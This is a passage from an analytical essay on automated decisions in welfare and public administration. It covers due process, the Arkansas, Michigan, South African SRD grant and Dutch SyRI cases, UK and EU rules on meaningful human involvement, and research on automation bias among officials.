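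Solum requires a right to participate before a decision becomes final, so dropping the early hearing need not make the decision illegitimate if claimants can still get a proper hearing afterwards. Dropping it might still be unjust for other reasons, such as leaving people hungry. But if the office dropped the later hearing as well, none of the 100,000 decisions would be legitimate under his view, however few of them were wrong. A hearing at which the official merely read out the score would not meet Solum's requirement either, because what the claimant says must be able to affect the result.

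### Arkansas and Michigan

Public offices often do not know their error rates. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that nearly half of the recipients were worse off. Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or help to reach a toilet. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems".

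A nurse would have noticed that he had no foot. He could have pointed this out at a hearing, but only if he had learned that the program counted foot problems. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors that the claimants' lawyers later found. The vendor and the people who wrote the algorithm could not or would not explain it either. According to Calo and Citron, a federal court barred the department from using the system. In a separate 2017 case, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the cuts, because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new rule.

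Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. Pasquale writes that it accused more than 40,000 people, billing them about five times their original benefits, and that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The 93 per cent comes from a state review of roughly 22,000 cases that the program had decided without human involvement. Accusations were wrong less often when officials had taken part, though still in large numbers. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

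Notice was a large part of the problem. People formally had a chance to respond, but the agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that they had stopped checking once they were back at work, and the program treated silence as a sign of fraud.

With error rates like Michigan's, the *Mathews* test would plainly require a hearing. But the agency did not know the rate while it was issuing the charges, and officials who believe their new system is accurate will assume a low one when they apply the test. The Court in *Mathews* told judges to give substantial weight to such officials' good-faith judgment. Hearings are also one of the main ways an agency discovers its mistakes, so an office that drops them because its program rarely errs may not notice when errors become more common. It could instead audit a random sample of decisions, which would be cheaper than hearing everyone. The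 auditors would have to talk to the claimants, though, because the file alone might not reveal an error like the finding that the amputee had no foot problems.

### Repair the procedure or rethink the agency

Danielle Keats Citron, who co-wrote the paper on Arkansas, had described many of these failures in 2008. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid coverage because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Citron proposed "technological due process", under which systems would record the rules and facts behind each decision, agencies would open their code to public testing, and the officials who hear appeals would learn how easily people defer to computers.

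These remedies aim to give claimants back what they had when people made the decisions. By 2021 Citron had come to think, with Ryan Calo, that the remedies missed a larger problem. The usual justification for Congress giving power to agencies is that the world is complicated and agencies have expertise and can adapt. An agency gives up both its expertise and its ability to adapt when it buys a system that its own staff cannot explain and that leaves them no discretion. Calo and Citron think this weakens the case for having the agency at all. They would still keep agencies, which they say have automated mostly because they were short of money, but they want them to choose technology that adds to their expertise.

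The argument fits Arkansas very well but is weaker where an agency understands a tool that outperforms its staff. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to identify patients at high risk of suicide, partly because psychiatrists are poor at predicting it. A department that tests such a model carefully and knows where it fails has gained expertise, even if no one there could say exactly why the model flagged a particular patient. Calo and Citron's objection applies mainly to agencies that cannot tell whether their software works.

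The administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese thinks existing American law can handle such systems. Agencies have never had to explain their decisions exhaustively. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer was accurate, but doesn't have to explain the physics. Coglianese argues that an agency could similarly describe what its algorithm is for and what data it uses, and show that it does at least as well as the old process. Judges already defer to agencies on technical questions. Administrative law exists largely to stop officials from abusing their discretion, and automation could even advance that aim, because a program can't be bribed and somebody has to state its objective precisely. He worries mainly about a lack of human empathy, and wants agencies to keep letting people talk to a person.

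The thermometer comparison suits a system that measures something better than one that makes a judgment. A company that doubts the inspector's reading can bring its own thermometer, but Marta has no second instrument to measure her chance of being overpaid. Whether someone is "fit for work" is also partly a question of what the law should demand of them. Checking a program against past decisions carries over any mistakes officials made in those decisions. Coglianese, writing with David Lehr, has conceded that the right to cross-examine might be meaningful only if the parties could fully explore the algorithm and its data. That would help a claimant with a lawyer and an expert witness, but few benefit claimants have either.

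Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* goes further than Coglianese by arguing for relaxing some rights. In many common-law countries, public bodies may not bind themselves to a rigid rule when the law requires them to use discretion. The article argues that this restriction may become counterproductive once machines allocate resources better than people do. It uses "noise" for the human tendency to treat similar people differently and "rigidity" for the machine tendency to treat different people the same. It argues for accepting a little more rigidity to get rid of noise, and for focusing the law on how agencies buy and test their systems.

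Better purchasing and testing would have helped in Arkansas, but tests and hearings catch different errors. Testing can reveal that a program is wrong twice as often about people with irregular shifts, which no single claimant could prove. It would not reveal that Marta's employer counted one of her shifts twice, but she can tell the office that herself. An agency that only tested its program would also leave Solum's question unanswered, because a certificate that the program is usually right gives a claimant little reason to accept a decision she can show is wrong.

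### Selling the right to a hearing

Pasquale wants a non-negotiable minimum in all but the most trivial or routine cases. People should be able to explain their case, get a judgment from a human being, receive an explanation of it, and appeal. The requirement of a human decision-maker is the most contested. Pasquale knows of no top court that has decided whether due process requires one, although the existing cases all arose when only a human could have made the decision. The requirement may also protect people less than it seems to if the human only signs what the machine recommends.

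Pasquale worries most that people will sell these rights. Suppose a state offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts for signs that they could work. If a machine learning program decides that they are fit to work, their benefits end and they cannot appeal.

On the invented figures above, this looks like a good bargain. The claimant gains $240 a year and gives up a hearing worth $28.80 on average, so even someone certain to face termination that year would come out ahead on average. Many libertarians would add that adults should be free to sell a right they do not expect to need. American courts have let employers make similar bargains with workers, who often sign away the right to sue.

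Pasquale replies that the offer changes what the state promised. A disability benefit comes with the chance to put your case to another person, and a state that removes this chance does more than add a small risk in exchange for $20. The Supreme Court rejected a cruder version of this in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), holding that a government may not create an entitlement and then define it so that the holder has no right to a fair procedure. Pasquale fears that states could use contracts to get around this rule, and argues that courts should refuse to enforce such deals even if claimants would on average be better off. Poor people are the most likely to accept, because they need the $20 now.

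The average also hides who would be harmed. Most claimants would collect the money and never miss the hearing, but a few would lose their income by mistake and have no hearing at which to say so. Other people would be harmed too, because nobody would learn from these cases that the program had a fault. And once most claimants had signed, officials might begin to suspect those who had not.

Signing the $20 agreement differs from skipping a hearing, so the state can't easily rely on Solum's theory, which requires only a right to participate that people are free not to use. A claimant who skips her hearing usually knows what the office has accused her of and has decided that she has nothing useful to say. Someone who signs the agreement gives up her answer to a future accusation by a program that may not exist yet. An office that wanted to save money could instead send her its reasons before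 offering her a settlement.

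## When an official signs what the machine recommends

Pasquale's minimum includes a human judgment, and legislators who worry about automation usually ask for the same thing, letting software do most of the work but requiring an official to check it. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies help governments justify using faulty software. Whether his criticism applies to Marta's refusal depends on what the official who signs it actually does, as do some of her legal rights.

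### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Governments mostly need the third exception. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

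In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court partly closed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, which is to have an official approve the machine's recommendation. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after getting a poor credit score for her from the company SCHUFA. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, adding that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would owe her no explanation if it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

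The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case, in which an Austrian woman failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that giving her a formula would not be enough.

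By the same reasoning, in the EU a vendor that scores rent claimants may itself be making the decisions if officials nearly always follow its scores. But a claimant would have to prove that officials do so, and the office holds the statistics that would show it.

In Britain, by contrast, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

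| Article | Main provision |
|---|---|
| 22A | A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it |
| 22B | Restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion |
| 22C | Requires the decision-maker to inform people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result |
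| 22D | Lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement |

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the looser test for the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore doesn't count as entirely automated if a human has that opportunity but never uses it.

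*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out a gap in the new rules. Article 22C's safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if the machine strongly influenced the result. Suppose one office lets its program refuse Marta's claim, while in another an official studies her file and then accepts the program's score. Article 22C requires the first office to give her all four safeguards but requires none from the second, where she may never learn that there was a score.

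British benefit claimants can still ask for a decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to a tribunal, so the gap matters less to Marta than to someone whose council uses a score to choose whom to investigate. In the EU, the second office's decision might count as automated anyway if its officials followed the score in nearly every case. The British test depends more on the official's part in the decision, although Article 22A requires whoever applies the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

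### A dispute about grammar schools

Huq argues that judges could fill the gap with a rule from a 1976 case. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. This left little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

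The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq would apply this duty of inquiry to software. An official who relies on a risk score would have to make reasonable inquiries not only about Marta but also about the scoring system, including whether it suits the purpose and how reliable it is. The more heavily the office relied on the score, the more it would have to find out.

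The duty is currently not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that public authorities decide for themselves how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can stay as it is, because what an official rationally needs to know already depends on the circumstances. If a score settles most of an office's cases, officials probably could not rationally ignore its error rate.

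English judges have come close to this under a different duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

Huq's proposal would make it riskier for an office to buy a score without asking questions. It would help Marta less, because she would have to discover that a score existed, find a lawyer and go to the High Court, normally within three months. If she won, the court would usually only tell the office to decide again. An office that had evaluated its model well could also satisfy the duty and still get her shifts wrong.

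### Seven and a half minutes

Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice that reviewers must also be confident that they can override the system without penalty. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

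To review Marta's refusal competently, an official needs her file, the main reasons for her score and some idea of how often the model is wrong about people with irregular shifts. The official also needs time to use this information, and that time is usually the most expensive requirement.

In a hypothetical office, a program recommends a decision on each of 2,400 claims a week. Ten officials each spend 30 hours a week reviewing them, so they have 7.5 minutes per claim. Reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, so the office would need 27 officials to do that for every claim.

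Now suppose that overriding the program takes another 25 minutes, because the official must write reasons and get a supervisor's approval. If 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, each official should override 24 of their 240 claims. That would take ten hours, a third of the week, and leave five minutes to read each file. An official who falls behind can catch up by accepting the program's recommendations, even if no one has ordered it.

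The office might do better to review fewer claims. Its ten officials could read 900 files properly each week, not counting the time needed for overrides. If the office chose those files well, for instance by picking refusals and claims from people with irregular incomes, 20 per cent of the recommendations in them might be wrong. Officials who caught 60 per cent of these errors would correct 108 decisions. If they skimmed all 2,400 claims and caught a fifth of the 240 errors, they would correct only 48.

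The other 1,500 decisions would then be openly automated, and under British law those claimants would get the safeguards in Article 22C, including the right to be told about the decision and to contest it. An official would no longer glance at their cases, but most of them would probably be better off, provided they have the time and confidence to use that right.

Offices have a reason to resist this, since calling a decision "assisted" spares them those duties. Employers already do something similar. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated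 Decision-Making Guidance*.

### What officials do with advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for information themselves. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), researchers first identified it in cockpit crews. The evidence that officials show the same bias is mixed.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Caseworkers could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that caseworkers lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. The low override rate doesn't prove that caseworkers deferred too much, because the program might usually have been right. But the program worked from a short questionnaire,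 so it is hard to believe that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Experiments in the Netherlands point the other way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. In two studies with 605 and 904 participants, and a third with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. Participants in the second study followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had just made them wary. These results are reassuring about algorithms in particular, but people may still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

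Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. A later study, covering four years, found that the workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that the algorithm alone would have produced.

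Bail judges in an American study were much less successful. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

Part of the explanation may be that hotline workers had heard the caller and could check details the score left out. A judge at a short bail hearing also sees the defendant, but seeing him may not help much in predicting whether he will return to court. Review seems most useful when officials have relevant information that the machine lacks, and telling them to be vigilant is a poor substitute. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a discriminatory system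 as a fair one.

### Whoever writes the draft

Most of these studies concern scores, which leave the official to write the decision. A language model can write the decision too. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) compares this to the Chinese court under the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was more than one man could handle, so the court came to rely on grand secretaries, who read incoming documents and attached slips with proposed replies. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one. The dynasty's official history records that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

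Niu's explanation is that the emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work out the matter from the beginning and write a new reply. The difference in effort is larger when the draft is fluent and cites the right precedents. In the same way, an official who receives a finished letter refusing Marta's claim can either sign it or do the work the software was supposed to save. It may not occur to anyone to award her half the money while she sends in more payslips, because that option isn't in the draft.

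The comparison is imperfect because grand secretaries had careers and allies to protect, and a language model in a benefits office does not. An office can also hire more officials, whereas an empire had only one emperor. But the analogy is stronger for the later Ming court, where emperors who tired of the paperwork let palace eunuchs apply the vermilion ink, so the emperor no longer gave even the approval himself.

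Niu also tests the argument on data from many countries between 2016 and 2024, and finds that states with more capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu reads this as consistent with capable governments absorbing failures internally, where voters cannot see them. But capable governments may instead have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations.

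An office could weaken the draft's influence fairly easily by having officials note a provisional view before they see it, or by having the model write one letter granting the claim and another refusing it. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, making people think before they saw an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it, but they least liked the designs that worked best, so managers should expect complaints.

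Niu adds that officials who override the machine and turn out to be wrong bear all the blame, while those who follow it can blame the system. Niu also describes the official's position using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone," meaning that the person nearest the accident absorbs the damage, as the front of a car does, although the machine had most of the control. These claims seem to conflict, since following the machine cannot both protect officials from blame and expose them to it. Perhaps it protects them inside the office, where everyone else follows it too, until a scandal breaks and the public asks who signed the letter.

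### Someone who can lose their job

Even if officials have enough time, two drafts and no fear of their managers, they will eventually have little reason to overrule the model if it keeps improving. Engin and colleagues think that a person must still decide some cases. Their "non-delegable core" consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance. In their view, a human being whom others can sanction, remove or overrule must take part in deciding these cases, not just supervise from a distance.

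Engin and colleagues base their argument on accountability, not on a claim that people decide better. Auditors can inspect a program's records, but the program cannot bear responsibility, so a chain of authorisation that ends in a program does not lead to anyone who can. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a different argument in the 1970s. He said computers should never make certain decisions because they lack wisdom and compassion, but a sufficiently wise machine would meet that objection.

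Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the people who wrote the program's rules have in effect made its decisions. They reply that the core contains exactly the cases that rules cannot settle in advance. The second is that another AI system could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain without putting a person at the end of it. The third, which they consider strongest, is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

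A harder objection to Engin and colleagues' principle is that it will fill offices with people who take the blame for decisions they do not control. Such people would not satisfy the principle, because Engin and colleagues reject "nominal" oversight by reviewers who lack the capacity or authority to contest a result. But they also argue that the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. They leave it to institutional design to keep the official's authority real, and their argument implies that this will get harder as systems improve. Giving officials real authority could also do harm. If the findings about bail judges hold more widely, some defendants will stay in jail because a judge overrode a better prediction.

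A person can also answer for a decision without being present when it is made, as ministers do for their caseworkers. Engin and colleagues could reply that a caseworker is also a person and might have refused to sign. That matters when the caseworker has an hour for the file. When the caseworker has only seven and a half minutes, it would be fairer to blame the manager who set the caseload, or the minister who bought a model without finding out how often it was wrong, because they had more control over the result and can lose their jobs.

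How much the principle demands therefore depends on which decisions belong to the core. Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as an example, alongside bail and child protection, and leave the boundary to people who work in each field. A state can pay an official to spend days deciding whether to take a child from its parents, but probably not to spend days on every rent claim, and calculating Marta's award from a fixed formula requires no moral judgment anyway. Deciding that she lied about her shifts does require moral judgment, and an official who signs that finding should have spoken to her first.

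## Rights: who owes the duty and who provides the remedy

An official should speak to Marta before accusing her of lying, but this helps her only if someone owes her that conversation and she can do something when it never happens. In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he separated them. In the strictest sense, a right is a claim-right, which always comes with a duty on the other side:

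X has a claim against Y that Y do A ⇔ Y owes X a duty to do A

A claim-right has a holder, someone who owes the duty, and something they owe. "The benefits office owes Marta £90 a week towards her rent" includes all three, but "Marta has a right to housing" leaves out who has to house her.

Hohfeld called the ability to change someone's legal position a power, and he called protection against another person's power an immunity. The office has a power to decide Marta's claim. If the constitution bars parliament from discriminating by religion, Marta has an immunity, and a statute that discriminates against her on that ground is void.

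Some rights limit what a government may do to people, and others entitle people to something from it. A state can respect many of the limits by not acting, for example by not reading a claimant's bank statements. Entitlements take money and staff, and someone has to decide who qualifies. The two kinds of rights often conflict when welfare is run through software, because a claimant may have to let a welfare office monitor her bank account to get the rent money it owes her.

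### What makes a claim worth having

A claim-right can exist in law and still be useless to Marta. To use it, she has to know that the office has broken its duty, and she needs a forum, such as a tribunal, that will hear her and can order a remedy. Officials must then obey the order.

Software rarely changes who holds the right, but it can change what the holder gets if the program counts something other than the "income" the statute specifies. In law the state still owes the duty, however many vendors and databases it uses. But Marta may struggle to find anyone who can correct a mistake, because the office blames the tax authority's records and the tax authority knows nothing about her claim.

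Automation most weakens people's ability to know that their rights have been breached. A caseworker who refuses Marta for a bad reason has to tell her the reason, and she may recognise that it is false. A program can refuse her with a short code that does not identify which shift or payment caused the refusal. If the program only selected her for investigation, she may never find out. Even a good tribunal with wide powers cannot help her if she does not know she has a case.

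### A grant that depended on a bank balance

Before 2020, poor adults in South Africa who were able to work could not get regular state support unless they had paid into unemployment insurance. In May 2020, the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month at first and now pays R370, about $23. The official food poverty line, the monthly cost of enough food for one adult, is R855.

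Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, describe how the vetting works. People apply online, in English. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks their details against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. Since mid-2022, it has also obtained from banks the total paid into each applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, the program refuses the grant for the month. It repeats the check every month, and in July 2024 it had 17.1 million applicants to assess.

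The bank check cannot distinguish wages from a loan. Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months, and asked those who had failed the check where the money came from. Only 31 of the 230 answers were about pay for work, while 51 were about money held for somebody else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes took payment through the respondent's account. The databases had different faults. In an average month, SASSA refused 13 respondents because they were registered for student aid, although the survey found that no respondent was receiving any.

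Refused applicants could appeal online, but they could not submit new evidence, so in practice the program ran the same check again. Applicants filed 10 million appeals in the 2023/24 financial year, and 98 per cent failed. The government presented this as an achievement, saying that "most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results."

Howson and colleagues judged that 76 per cent of their respondents qualified for the grant in an average month. This is not the program's error rate, because the survey looked for people who had gone without the grant, and it relied on what they said about their income. The four researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which took the government to court over the grant. The figure for failed appeals is harder to dismiss because it came from the government.

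Black Sash, a human rights organisation, told Daily Maverick (2025) that applicants often do not understand why SASSA declined them or how to appeal. Biometric Update's *Digitization of South Africa's social protection system undermines constitutional rights* describes research that uses the term "accountability displacement" for a related problem, recipients' difficulty in telling who is responsible when the system fails.

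### The judgment and the appeal

The institute and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in 2023, partly in the public interest. In January 2025 the Gauteng High Court decided almost every point in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

| Rule or practice | What the High Court held |
|---|---|
| Applications online only | Invalid. People may also apply at SASSA's offices |
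| Any deposit can count as income | "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments |
| Any help can count as financial support | It must be regular, and the person must have a legal right to it |
| Database and bank checks | Invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | Invalid |
| Payments stop when the budget runs out | Invalid |
| R624 income limit and R370 grant | Invalid. The minister must produce a plan within four months to raise both |

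South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance, and requires the state to realise it progressively within its available resources. Judge Leonard Twala agreed that the government may take precautions against fraud, but held that they must be reasonable. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and the judge called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own records current.

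He also concluded that the checks had an ulterior purpose of saving money by keeping eligible people out. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury denied this motive and said the checks were meant to identify people who did not qualify. The judge inferred the purpose largely from the government's numbers, so that finding may be the easiest part of the judgment to attack. An appeal court could reject it and still find that treating a loan as income is unreasonable.

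The order against the bank check went further than it had to. The applicants in the case had suggested, as an alternative, that SASSA report to the court on how it could fix the check and ignore the results until it had done so. The judge instead struck the check down, which would leave SASSA relying mainly on what grant applicants say about themselves.

None of this has taken effect, because in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the judgment. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports the Treasury's estimate that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. SASSA's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal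 and have the information corrected. That would be a good answer if appellants could submit new evidence, which the government had conceded in the High Court they should be able to do.

According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the applicants described a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent failure rate for appeals as a "massive red flag". The judges seemed most troubled by the online form. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone.

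The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. Someone wrongly refused every month since the High Court's judgment would by then have lost about R8,140, even though a judge had agreed with them about nearly everything. The government's plan for a permanent replacement is also on hold until the court rules. *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026) alleges that the Treasury has pressed SASSA to extend the same kind of checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

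### A Dutch law that failed on privacy

The Dutch government gave up much sooner when it lost a similar case. Its System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined residents' data from different public bodies and picked out people who seemed more likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The state argued that the law had enough privacy safeguards.

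On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against the state, holding that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. According to De Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, a large part of the problem was that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the law had no binding effect.

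The claimants did not have to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. SyRI's secrecy would have defeated most individual complaints, but here it counted against the government, though it also limited what the court could decide. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) explains that the judges thought the targeting of poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination by social class or migrant status, but they lacked the information to decide. They also refused to order the government to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

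In April 2020 the Dutch government announced that it would not appeal. Complying was fairly easy because the claimants had relied on a right that limits the state, which the state could respect by switching SyRI off. South Africa can't comply in the same way. If SASSA switches off its checks, it still has to decide whom to pay, and adding each person it wrongly refused costs R370 a month. Courts will probably find it easier to stop an intrusive program than to secure a working one for people who depend on it.

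The Netherlands still pools data about its residents. In 2024 its parliament passed a law that lets four partnerships of public bodies, some of which work with private companies, share and analyse personal data for purposes that include fighting financial and organised crime. Critics nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". Since December 2022 the government has also published a register of the algorithms that public bodies use.

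### When no single refusal looks wrong

While the SyRI case was in court, the Dutch agency that pays student grants was using its own risk profile. Students who lived away from their parents got more money, and the agency sent inspectors to check whether they did. From 2012 to 2023, it chose many of the addresses to inspect based on the student's age, type of course and distance from the parents' home. The profile did not include ethnicity, but students from migrant families were more likely to match it.

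A student fined by the agency could dispute whether she lived at the address, though the inspector might have had good evidence that she did not. But she could not see which students the inspectors had never visited. Journalists eventually noticed that almost all the students who had gone to lawyers came from migrant families, and research using national statistics confirmed the bias. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students.

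The accumulation problem arises when decisions that may each look defensible together harm a group. A tribunal that hears one claim at a time will miss the harm. For example, suppose an office handles 10,000 claims, of which 2,000 come from mothers who receive money for their children. Its program wrongly refuses 6 per cent of these mothers and 2 per cent of everyone else.

| Group | Claims | Wrongly refused | If one in ten appeals |
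|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers receiving money for children | 2,000 | 120 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 160 | 16 |
| All claimants | 10,000 | 280 | 28 |

Overall, the office wrongly refuses fewer than 3 per cent of claimants. Most successful appeals come from outside the group, and different judges hear them in different months. A mother who wins gets her money, but the program goes on refusing other mothers three times as often as everyone else.

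Howson and colleagues found signs of something like this in South Africa. Among people who qualified, women were more likely to be refused, possibly because they more often receive money for children in their care. A larger pattern involved the budget, which for 2023/24 covered about half of those who qualified. Yet Howson and colleagues knew of nobody whom SASSA had refused for lack of money, and officially everyone it turned away had failed an eligibility test. If the judge was right about the motive, the government was rationing the grant through millions of small findings about people's bank accounts, and nobody could have shown this by appealing against one of them.

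Collective actions can put the whole pattern before a court. South Africa's constitution allows people to sue on behalf of a group or in the public interest, so two organisations could challenge rules that affected millions. A collective action can also change the rule for people who never complained. But it depends on an organisation having the money and time for a case that may last years, and on getting data from the government it is suing.

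An audit can find the pattern before anyone sues. In the example, an auditor who rechecked 400 random claims from each group would expect to find 24 wrongful refusals among the mothers and 8 among the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the auditor needs to know which claimants belong to the group, and an office may not record that, often for good privacy reasons. The Dutch researchers solved this problem by using figures from the national statistics office. An audit also doesn't force anyone to act, so someone must have the power to switch the program off if it fails the audit.

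A public register does less, but it lets campaigners and auditors find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it. The Dutch register would be more useful to claimants if every entry gave error rates for different groups and named the official who can correct a mistake.

### A person, or a machine that works

Some lawyers and campaigners want a right to a human decision, under which the state could take away someone's income or liberty only if a person had decided that it should. European data-protection law already grants part of this right. One argument for it is that every rule sometimes gives the wrong result, and a person can recognise a case the rule was not written for. Another is about respect, since a claimant is asking the state to acknowledge what it owes her, and a program cannot acknowledge anything. Engin and colleagues would add that someone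 must be answerable for the result.

Hohfeld's analysis gives limited support to the view that a person must make the decision. The state owes Marta her rent money whether a caseworker or a program works out the amount, just as a shop owes you a parcel even if a robot packs it. Her claim requires someone to answer for the duty, but that person need not have made the decision.

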